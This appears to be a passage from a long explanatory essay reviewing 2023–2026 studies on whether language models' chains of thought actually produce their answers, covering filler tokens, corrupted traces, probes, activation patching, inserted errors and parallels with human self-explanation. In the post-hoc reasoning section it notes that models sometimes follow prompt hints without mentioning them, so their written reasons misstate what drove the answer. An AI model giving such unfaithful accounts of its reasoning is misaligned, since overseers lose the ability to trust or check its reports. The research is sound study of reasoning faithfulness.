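Filler tokens are a simpler way to give a model more passes without any relevant content. Early tests found no benefit. A row of dots did not help LaMDA, and Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, reported the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. They warned against assuming that larger models would not benefit either. In their own experiments, small transformers learned to use filler, but only with training designed for the purpose, on problems whose parts the network could work out in parallel.

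The restriction to parallel work is consistent with the argument about layers. The dots are the same whatever the network computes, so they let it do more calculations in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found that recent models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that gained. On questions that require a chain of three facts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% correctly with no filler and 34% after 300 counting tokens. Greenblatt found that repeating the question also helps. The repeated question has meaning but adds no reasoning. It may help because the network processes each word of the first copy using only the text up to that word, while every word of the second copy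 can draw on the whole question.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came before every answer. These are eight of the models:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
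|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

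Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. But unlike with most of the other models, the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its response, and they warn that selection effects may have influenced this result. The same limitations apply to GPT-5.2. The researchers say the gains from filler are small compared with those from a real chain of thought on the same problems.

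Brauer and colleagues examined the internal states of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, during the filler. One task asks for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, 74 + 6. Kimi K2 answered 27% of these questions correctly without filler and 36% with it. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% without filler to 61% with it. The researchers translated the internal states at the filler positions into their nearest tokens and found the first number near the start of the filler, the second later on, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

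To test whether the model uses these states, the researchers replaced those at the filler positions with states from another question. When the task was to add a number to a single fact, such as Mozart's age at death, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's most likely outputs, and the model gave it in 13% of cases. Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses filler to work on the question.

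Extra computation doesn't explain every gain from filler. Baherwani and colleagues stopped Qwen3-235B's filler positions from drawing on anything earlier, including the question, and filler still helped with multiplication in a version of the test without solved examples. The model can't have been working on the question at those positions. The filler may have changed how it spread its attention or how it went about answering. The kind of filler also matters, in ways that nobody has explained. Lists of animals or fruits reduced another Qwen model's multiplication accuracy to almost 0%, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length.

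### Four texts before the same answer

One can test what a chain of thought contributes by comparing a model's answers after no text, filler, corrupted text and genuine text. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They tested five open reasoning models, three Qwen3 and two GPT-OSS, on multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They had each model write a chain, gave some or all of it back, and made the model answer immediately with a single letter. They then replaced the chain with other text of the same length.

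| Text before the answer | What it would show | Change from no text, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Filler (random tokens) | If it beats no text, extra passes or a longer context help by themselves | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Corrupted (a chain for another question) | If it beats filler, the form of reasoning helps whatever its subject | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Corrupted (the right chain, tokens shuffled) | If it beats filler, the right words help even in the wrong order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
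| Genuine (the model's own chain) | If it beats both corrupted texts, what it says about this question helps | +18.1 to +33.1 |

On these questions, nearly all of the gain depends on the model reasoning coherently about the question it was asked. Reasoning about something else did not help and may have hurt.

Two things weaken this conclusion. Some of the gain from the genuine text may again come from copying, since accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the chain. Random tokens are also a harsh test of filler, because nothing in the models' training prepared them for such text. Brauer and colleagues found that even scrambled counting helped less than counting in order. A model may need the extra passes that a genuine chain provides but be unable to use them when the text is random.

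Ballon and colleagues also gave one model's unfinished chain of reasoning to another, usually stronger, model, using questions that the first model had got wrong. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model had to answer immediately, it repeated the first model's wrong answer 50% to 66% of the time after reading 80% of the chain, and 28% to 51% of the time after reading 20%. The questions in the two groups aren't quite the same, and two models can choose the same wrong option independently. But the second model repeated the error more often when it had read more of the chain, which wouldn't happen if the text served only as room for computation.

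### More words for the same plan

If the benefit came from extra passes, a model should do better when it takes longer over the same reasoning. Comparing long and short chains directly is misleading, because models write more when they have trouble with a question. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) avoided this problem by having each of 25 models answer the same question many times. They then paired chains that followed the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden.

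On the MATH-500 competition problems, the longer chains of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate than their shorter ones. For the five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, the longer chains were 1.9 points more accurate. Length had no clear effect on MATH-500 for models without reasoning training, but it helped some of them on the easier GSM8K problems (Mistral-7B by 7.9 points). Wang and Reid had a language model label what the extra text was doing, without telling it which chain had succeeded. Restating and elaborating made no difference in any group. Among the R1 imitators and the independent reasoning models, checking a result was more common in the longer chains that succeeded than in those that failed.

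These pairs show that words beyond those needed for the plan add little unless the model uses them to check something. They don't show how a model performs when it writes no text, since even the shorter chain contains the whole plan.

In a separate test in the same paper, Wang and Reid padded short correct solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padded versions scored from 2.5 points below the short ones to 4.9 points above them. Fuller explanations of about the same length beat the padded versions on every model, by 2 to 25 points. But when Wang and Reid rewrote models' own chains in more words, keeping the facts and steps the same, accuracy typically rose by 1 to 4 points. So good prose seems to help a little even when it adds no steps.

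Prose may matter less in pure calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables (2025)* reports that removing everything but numbers and symbols from the chains made little difference to accuracy. Replacing each number with a single special token even improved results on five-digit multiplication, although it worsened them on problems with larger numbers. These findings support Kambhampati's group in one respect, since the text needn't read like reasoning, but the tokens still help by storing results that belong to the problem.

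The style of the text may also explain why it helps. Kim and colleagues (2026) treat the chains of reasoning models as conversations between shifting voices, and suggest that these "societies of thought" explain why the models do well. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati's group classes this work with other attempts to find human patterns in the tokens, in this case by using a language model to read them. But Kim and colleagues also altered conversational features, which is better evidence than labelling them. However, a model that argues with itself more often probably also checks its work more often, and Wang and Reid's results suggest that the checking could explain the benefit.

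### Remembering a fact

Writing before answering also helps models with questions that require only recall, such as who directed a film. In *Thinking to Recall*, a study from Google Research and two Israeli universities, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning let models produce correct answers that were otherwise practically out of reach.

Researchers separate two causes of the improvement. One is a buffer effect, in which generating more tokens lets the model do more computation before it answers, regardless of what the tokens mean. The other is priming, in which writing down related facts helps the model recall the answer. For example, before naming a film's director, a model might write down the film's year, lead actor and studio. None of these facts implies the director's name, but each makes it easier to retrieve. Priming therefore depends on the meaning of the text,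 even though the text isn't an argument.

Priming, unlike a pure buffer, can hurt accuracy when the intermediate facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invents facts along the way, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Preferring chains with no invented facts also improved accuracy, which suggests that the link isn't only because models invent more about subjects they know little about.

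*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports the idea that writing helps models access stored knowledge. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Gemini and GPT-5 models had stored but couldn't produce directly, compared with 5% to 15% of the facts they hadn't stored. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the right reasoning for this purpose as "whatever elicits the memory", so the reasoning need not be deductive or make sense to people.

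### Training from scratch and prompting a trained model

The results conflict most sharply on text about the wrong problem. In the maze experiments, such text raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, while Ballon and colleagues found that it did nothing or did harm. Both results can be right, because the models had learned different things. Valmeekam's networks saw half a million examples in which the trace had nothing to do with the maze, so training would have discouraged them from relying on it. Ballon's models had learned to write chains about the question they were asked, and were then given a chain about something else.

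Valmeekam and colleagues also ran the experiment on a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning it on 50,000 mazes with the traces in plain English.

| Fine-tuning data | Mazes like the training ones | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Routes only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

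They describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, pointing to the large gain over the original model, but that model had no training on the task. Compared with the model trained on routes alone, the model trained on swapped traces did no better here and clearly worse on the caves. Correct traces helped a great deal on the long corridors but did some harm on the caves. The benefit of irrelevant text therefore seems to depend on training from scratch, perhaps because a network with random parameters has to learn from the traces what a grid is. The evidence is thin, since scores near 100% leave no room for a gain, and Qwen3-8B may already have been trained on mazes.

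Tests of filler on pretrained models also disagree, so training from scratch can't explain the difference. DeepSeek V3 improved with rows of dots, while Ballon's models gained almost nothing from random tokens. DeepSeek V3 is much larger, its prompts included examples with filler, and its questions needed only a step or two, which a network can complete within its layers if it has more token positions for computation. Size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, though, because *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions from spaces, full stops and similar filler, with larger gains for smaller models.

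Commercial reasoning models are first pretrained on ordinary text, which should lead them to produce chains that relate to the question. If later reinforcement learning rewards only the answer and the format, as it did for R1-Zero, nothing in the reward preserves that connection. In the scattered-walls mazes, the traces became less valid as the routes improved. Nobody can check a long chain in English the same way, because no program can decide whether each sentence is a valid step.

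## The view that the answer is settled before the text is written

If a model's routes through a maze can improve while its traces become less valid, something other than the written search may be producing the routes. Perhaps the model settles on its answer before it starts to write, and its chain of thought only justifies that answer. Researchers call such text post-hoc reasoning.

The fact that a chain of thought comes before an answer doesn't show that it produced the answer. A model that can immediately say that Paris is the capital of France may still write a paragraph about France first, because it was trained to write before answering. Models also sometimes follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, in which case the reasons they write can't be the whole cause of the answer.

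### Three tests

Suppose someone asks a model for 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model writes "5! = 1x2x3x4x5", then "1x2x3x4x5 = 120", and answers 120. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) proposes two tests for whether the answer depended on those lines and illustrates both with this example.

In the first test, the researcher cuts the chain after the first line and has the model answer immediately. If it still answers 120, it didn't need the second line. If it answers 50, as in the illustration, the second line changed the answer. In the second test, the researcher changes the second line to "1x2x3x4x5 = 100" and lets the model continue. A model that had already settled on 120 should still give that answer, while a model that uses the text to get its answer should answer 100.

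The third test leaves the text alone and looks for the answer in the model's internal states. The researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the internal state at one token and predicts the answer. In its simplest form, the probe calculates

$$\hat{y} = \underset{d}{\arg\max}\,(W h + b)_d$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers that makes up the internal state, $W$ and $b$ are numbers the probe learns from thousands of examples, and $d$ stands for each possible answer. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. If it can identify the answer from the states at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, those states already contain information about the answer.

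### Short chains in 2023

Lanham and colleagues ran the first two tests on a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They had the model write 100 chains for each question, typically about four sentences long. They cut each chain after every sentence and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it did after the full chain. They plotted this rate against the fraction of the chain the model had seen, and used the area above the curve to measure how much the answer depended on the text. The area is zero if the answer never changes and grows as the text changes it more often. They calculated the same measure for chains in which they inserted an error written by another language model.

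| Task | Dependence (cutting short) | Dependence (inserted error) | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
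| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra task. How often it changed the answer had little to do with whether it helped. On LogiQA, the model changed its answer often, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point, so the chain must have replaced almost as many right answers with wrong ones as it corrected.

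The low score on ARC Easy is weaker evidence than it looks that the model settles its answer before writing. The model was right 96% of the time both with and without a chain of thought, so the two answers must both be right, and therefore identical, on at least 92% of questions, whatever the chain does. A model could ignore its first guess, work out every answer in writing, and still look as if it had settled the answer beforehand. On questions the model can answer without a chain, cutting the chain short can't tell us whether the model did this or settled the answer first.

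Inserted errors are a better test here because they push the model towards a different answer. On ARC Easy, dependence on the text was still only 0.07, which suggests that the model relied little on it. But multiple-choice questions can hide dependence. In one example, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. After an inserted error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues write that the model often picks the nearest option in such cases, but the option nearest to 6% is 7.2%. If the model had chosen that, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the error had changed its calculation.

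Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models depended less on their chains of thought on most tasks, and that models depended less on them for easier addition problems. They suggest that a model relies on the chain when it can't do the task without one. If so, a small model may need a chain for a question that a large model can answer without one, and whether the reasoning on a task is post-hoc depends on the model.

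### Hundreds of tokens after the last change

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences, which leaves more room for text that doesn't change the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made such models answer before the first sentence of their chains and again after every sentence. For each question, they looked for the last point at which the answer changed. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the range across these models.

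| Task | Questions on which the answer never changed | Share of tokens written after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Mathematics, mostly with numerical answers | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |

(The last column seems to cover only chains in which the answer changed at some point. Otherwise the figures for choosing a tool would be close to 100%.)

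Datta and colleagues report that about half of the tokens come after the last change, but the figures in their results average about 42%. On three harder sets of questions, including the 2026 AIME, the share was between 32% and 67%.

In their headline result, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer on only 32% of questions. That figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Of the 3,500 questions, 1,000 involved choosing a tool, and the model almost always kept its first choice on those. It changed its answer at least once on about 80% of the mathematics problems. The 32% also seems to leave out brief changes that the model soon reversed, which the researchers smoothed away as noise. Counting those brings the total to about 37%.

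The researchers then tried to use the result to save tokens. They trained a probe to predict whether the current answer would match the final one, and stopped the model when the predicted probability of a match was high. For Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. On mathematics, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4%. So the models could have skipped much of their text, at least on these questions.

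An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model had settled on it before writing, because on multiple-choice questions the researchers recorded only the most probable option. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 40% before it writes anything, and the other three options 20% each. After working through the problem, it gives C 97%. The recorded answer is C throughout, although the text turned a weak guess into a confident answer. If the working had supported B, the model might well have switched.

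Text after the last change of answer may also be useful. A model that solves an equation and substitutes the result back in will keep its answer if the check succeeds and change it if the check fails. A successful check looks redundant afterwards, but its outcome was uncertain until the model did it. The share of tokens after the last change includes both these checks and explanations, and Wang and Reid's work suggests that the checks are the part of a longer chain most likely to help.

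### Looking for the answer in the internal states

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used probes on problems simple enough to follow every step. A typical problem is

$$A = 1 + B, \quad B = 2 + 3, \quad A = \,?$$

The model saw three worked examples and then wrote its own chain in the same format, working out that B is 5 and then that A is 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the training problems.

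Kudo and colleagues tested nine models with between 3 and 34 billion parameters. Before the chain of thought began, the best probe for the final answer, A, was right between 18% and 26% of the time. Five of the nine models had the same score, 17.8%, so those probes had probably learned only which digit was most common. Once the models were writing, probes could read A at least 93% of the time. For B, an intermediate value that takes only one addition, probes were right between 29% and 67% of the time before the chain and at least 95% of the time during it. So the models had done some of the first step while reading the question, but there was little sign of the final answer. The value of each variable became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers added a variable that the answer didn't need, probes never read its value reliably.

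A probe shows only that information is present, so the researchers also tested whether the model used it. They used activation patching, as Brauer and colleagues did in their filler experiments, replacing some of the model's internal states with states from a second problem. When they replaced states in the chain, the model often gave the answer to the second problem. Replacing states in the question had little effect. The answer depended mostly on the latest line that contained the number the model needed, which is expected if the chain works as memory.

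But Kudo and colleagues kept the text of the chain fixed while they replaced the hidden states. With "A = 1 + 5" already written, the model had only one addition left to do. The experiment shows that the model takes its answer from the chain when the chain is there, but it can't show whether the hidden states in the question had already shaped the chain's content, a question outside the study's scope.

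Other researchers have read answers before the chain begins. In a 2025 study by Kyle Cox, a probe could do this for some tasks with two possible answers, such as questions about sports. Kudo and colleagues reply that a model can answer those questions from knowledge alone. Cox's probe, too, struggled on the one task in the study that needed step-by-step deduction.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found the same division across 12 tasks. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. One task is to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The question contains the whole sequence, so the model had all the information it needed to work out the answer in advance. But when the smaller model had counted all but the last digit, the probe gave the right answer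 a probability of only 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. The results for Qwen3-32B were similar.

On general-knowledge questions, the probes detected some information about the answer within the first few tokens of the chain. Xu and colleagues regard this as a rough impression of the answer, because the probes were less accurate than the model was when it answered directly. But this gap also shows that the probes missed some information, because if a model can answer correctly without a chain, the information must be available in its internal states, even if a small classifier can't extract it. This is less of a concern for the digit-counting task, where the model's direct answers were also close to chance.

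Xu and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B skip the chain whenever the probe's confidence was high at the start. This happened on 16% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12% of MMLU questions and none of the digit-counting problems, and overall accuracy barely changed. With a less strict threshold, the shares for CommonsenseQA and MMLU rose to 29% and 20%. These are still much lower than in Datta and colleagues' study, where models never changed their answers on half or more of the multiple-choice questions. The two studies used different questions and models, and Xu and colleagues' shares depend on the threshold, but one would expect such a gap if many of the unchanged answers began as guesses.

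Probes can also find information that a model doesn't use. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave Google's Gemma-2-9B sequences of nested brackets and asked which closing bracket came next. A probe could read how many brackets were open with 82% accuracy, but the model got none of the questions right. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had the relevant information and failed to use it. The example is imperfect because the chain of thought itself states the number of open brackets, and that number alone isn't enough to determine which kind of bracket to close. But it shows why a successful probe can't establish that an answer was settled unless someone also changes the internal states and observes the effect.

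### When errors carry through

Two studies from September 2026 examined how far answers depend on the written steps. One of them, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), tested the effect of inserted errors again on a larger scale. Jia and Mu took reasoning chains that had led to correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could then follow the error to a wrong answer, correct it openly (with a phrase such as "wait, the problem says 3, not 7"), or carry on as if the error weren't there.

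The tasks were GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Each cell shows the model's ordinary accuracy on the task, followed by how often it gave a wrong answer after an inserted error.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
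| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

For all three models, errors carried through more often on tasks the model found harder. This agrees with what Lanham and colleagues suggested in 2023. The paper's introduction can be read as saying the opposite, because it equates difficulty with accuracy and then describes it as rising, but in the results dependence rises as accuracy falls.

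The kinds of error differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu also compared cases where the kinds of error were the same. Across 29 MMLU subjects with the same format and kinds of error, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Wrong numbers carried through 3.9% of the time on GSM8K but 64.5% of the time on a harder arithmetic task.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard had similar accuracy (55% and 58%), but errors carried through 12% of the time for Llama and 41% for Gemma. The DeepSeek model, which had learned from R1's chains, was right about as often on GSM8K (39%) as Llama was on BIG-Bench Hard (40%), but errors carried through 5% of the time for DeepSeek and 66% for Llama.

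Some of the wrong answers may have had another cause. Two people checked a sample of the results by hand and found that errors had carried through in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The benchmarks fall in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

A model can follow an inserted error without having relied on the original step. Some of the insertions are confident statements that a wrong option is correct. A model that hasn't learned the fact may answer accordingly, much as it might if the question contained a false statement. This shows that text can change the answer when the model is uncertain, but not that the model based its original answer on the steps it wrote.

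Conversely, a model that reaches the right answer after an error in its chain has not necessarily ignored its reasoning. Jia and Mu draw that conclusion about easy tasks, where they say "the model ignores its own reasoning". If "23 − 20 = 3" in the cafeteria problem is changed to "23 − 20 = 7" and the model continues with "3 + 6 = 9", it has ignored the 7, but it may have redone the subtraction from the numbers in the text and then used its new line to reach the answer. A model that can repair one line may still need the chain. When He and colleagues erased whole chains, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by more than 50 points.

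A model that openly corrects an error must have read it, so the DeepSeek model may follow fewer errors because it reads its text more closely. The study doesn't establish how often the models corrected an error and how often they passed over it without comment. Another language model sorted these cases, and the share it labelled as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions.

Ye and colleagues report a case that fits the post-hoc view better. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of their true-or-false logic questions correctly. When the researchers corrupted a step in its reasoning chain and cut off the rest, its confidence in the right answer rose on average, so the chain was apparently hindering it. On the same questions, the confidence of Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek coding model fell, so models of similar size can differ in whether they need the text.

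The position of the error also matters. In Jia and Mu's tests, 33.5% of errors carried through when they came a quarter of the way into the chain, but only 22.5% did when they came three-quarters of the way in. An early error can affect more of the steps that follow. Ye and colleagues instead made the model answer right after the corrupted step, and its confidence fell most when that step came 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. They conclude that the model hardly uses what comes after this point. But on the logic questions, the last step was the most influential for two of their three models.

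### Changing the states and leaving the words

Editing the text changes both the words the model reads and the internal states it computes from them. In the other study from September 2026, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared such edits with changing the states alone. They gave two small Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented names, so that the models couldn't know the answers from training, and asked questions that required two to six consecutive lookups. The models wrote down the result of each lookup.

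For each step, the researchers worked out what the final answer would be if that lookup had given a different name. They either changed the name in the text or left the text alone and inserted the internal states from a run in which the model had written the other name. They counted only answers that matched the one they had worked out, to exclude cases where the change merely confused the model.

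With Qwen3-4B, changing the text produced the predicted answer 88% of the time, and changing the states produced it 77% of the time. The gap between the two methods shrank from 20 percentage points on the shortest questions, which had two lookups, to 7 on questions with six. Inserting the same states at an unrelated position produced the predicted answer 11% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that most written steps affect the answer, but that editing the text overstates how many.

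The second conclusion is less secure than the first. Even when the researchers changed the states of the underlying fact in the question, the model gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so the method seems to miss some real effects. It also replaces the states at only one layer, so later tokens can still draw on the original name through the layers below. Inserting states may therefore understate how much a model depends on a step, although editing the text may exaggerate it.

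The results on difficulty conflict with Jia and Mu's. For Qwen3-4B, dependence stayed between 75% and 79% however many lookups the question needed. For the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, whereas it would have risen under Jia and Mu's pattern.

The conflict may be only apparent for the larger model. It answered correctly and in the right format on 224 of the 250 questions, so extra lookups made the chain longer without making the task much harder for it. That explanation doesn't fit the smaller model, which did so on only 120. The strict scoring may have contributed, because the model has to complete all the remaining lookups correctly to reach the predicted answer. A model that gets each lookup right 90% of the time will get five in a row right only 59% of the time. But such errors would usually produce a third answer, and third answers never made up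 more than 19% of the reported results. The smaller model seems to have kept its original answer on many of the longer questions, and nobody has yet shown how it reached that answer.

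## The view that writing helps models as it helps people

Editing a chain of thought can show that an answer depends on it, but not why putting steps into words would help. One explanation comes from psychology. Students who explain a text to themselves tend to understand it better, and a model that writes out its reasoning may benefit in a similar way. Lombrozo, a psychologist at Princeton, develops this parallel at length. However, some of the best-known human evidence comes from people talking rather than writing, and the gains from writing are modest.

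### Students who explain to themselves

*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) summarises a 1989 study in which eight college students read worked examples from a physics textbook and said what they understood of each line. The four who later did best on the book's problems scored 82% and had given 15.3 explanations per example, while the other four scored 46% and had given 2.8. *The Content of Self-Explanations* describes explanations that generalised beyond the example's statements and filled gaps in the students' understanding of the principles.

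Students who explain more may simply be better students. To test this, Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-graders to explain aloud each of the 101 sentences in a passage about the human circulatory system. At 22 points the experimenter also asked what a particular part of the system was for. After reading that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, one student inferred that it was like a wall and kept the blood on the two sides from mixing. Ten other students read the passage twice without prompts.

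The students who explained scored 32 percentage points higher after reading than before, and those who read twice scored 22 points higher. On the harder questions, such as why a hole in the septum would make the distribution of oxygen less efficient, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. All the students who explained the most ended up with a correct picture of the circulation, but many of the others did not. Explaining took 2 hours 5 minutes on average and reading twice took 1 hour 6 minutes, so some of the difference may come from the extra study time. The experimenter's questions may also have drawn the students' attention to what mattered.

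In 2018 Kiran Bisra's team at Simon Fraser University pooled 69 comparisons of this kind, with 5,917 learners in all. The team measured the effect as the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation $s$, which is the typical spread of scores within a group:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{explained}} - \text{mean}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

The British Psychological Society gives the average effect of self-explanation as 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who explained did better than about 71% of students who weren't prompted to.

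The advantage shrank to 0.35 when the control group received a ready-made explanation. The advantage was 0.72 in studies where explaining took longer than the alternative and 0.41 where the times were equal. This difference could be due to chance, and most studies didn't report the times. Research on models has the same difficulty, since a chain of thought adds both content and computation.

Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a German summary of Bisra's results, also lists them by what students had to explain.

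| What the students explained | Effect size | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a named concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| A part of the material, such as the last paragraph | 0.68 | 12 |
| The reasons for someone else's choice | 0.43 | 8 |
| The reasons for their own choice | 0.42 | 20 |
| Their own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |

Only the difference between the table's top and bottom rows was statistically significant, and the bottom row is based on three studies. It makes sense that explaining a subject would teach more about it than explaining one's own performance.

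Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains immediately after students used self-explanation, but much more limited evidence of gains after a delay or in ordinary classrooms.

### Gains from writing in school

Research on "writing to learn" examines whether students learn a subject better when their lessons include writing about it. Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson (2004), in *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement*, combined results from 48 school programmes and found a small positive effect. Each study compared students whose lessons placed more emphasis on writing with students who had conventional lessons, according to Viechtbauer's *Studies on the Effectiveness of Writing-to-Learn Interventions*. Effects were larger in longer programmes but smaller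 when individual assignments were longer. They were also larger when students were prompted to reflect on their own learning, which seems inconsistent with the bottom row of the table above.

*The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments with school students of all ages and found an average effect of 0.30. On the same bell-curve assumption, the average student who wrote would score above about 62% of those who didn't. The benefit was much the same in all three subjects, and no feature of the writing tasks made a reliable difference. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023) gives 0.42 for argumentative texts and 0.34 for informational ones, but only seven studies used argumentative texts and the margins of error overlap widely. Clearing House Unterricht also warns that the analysis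 includes studies of a kind that tends to overestimate effects.

The two sets of studies differ in their settings and control groups, so the gap between 0.55 and 0.30 doesn't mean that explaining works better than writing. The methods also overlap, because students wrote their explanations in most of the studies Bisra's team combined, though both of Chi's experiments used speech. Graham's experiments compared students who wrote with control groups that generally did no writing to support their learning, so the results can't separate the effect of writing from that of the thinking that goes with it. Silent explanation is even harder to study because nobody can count the explanations. Some of Chi's students who read the passage twice may have explained it to themselves this way.

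An editorial in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*, "Writing is thinking" (2025), makes the bolder claim that writing a scientific article helps researchers think in an orderly way and find their main message, and that they lose this if a language model writes the article for them. As evidence, it cites a study that used electrodes to record students' brain activity while they handwrote or typed single words. Handwriting produced more widespread connectivity between brain regions. But the students weren't composing anything, and typing, which is how most scientists write their articles, didn't produce this pattern. The school studies give the editorial's claim better, though still modest, support.

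### Learning without new information

Lombrozo calls the general phenomenon "learning by thinking", meaning learning without new information from outside. This seems paradoxical, because if everything you need is already in your head, it isn't obvious what remains to be learned.

She answers that a mind can hold information in a form it can't readily use. You may know that today is Wednesday, and that you shouldn't park in a certain campus lot on Wednesdays, and still drive there. Once you put the two facts together, you know to park elsewhere. Changing a number from Roman to Arabic numerals adds no information either, but makes it easy to see whether the number is odd or even.

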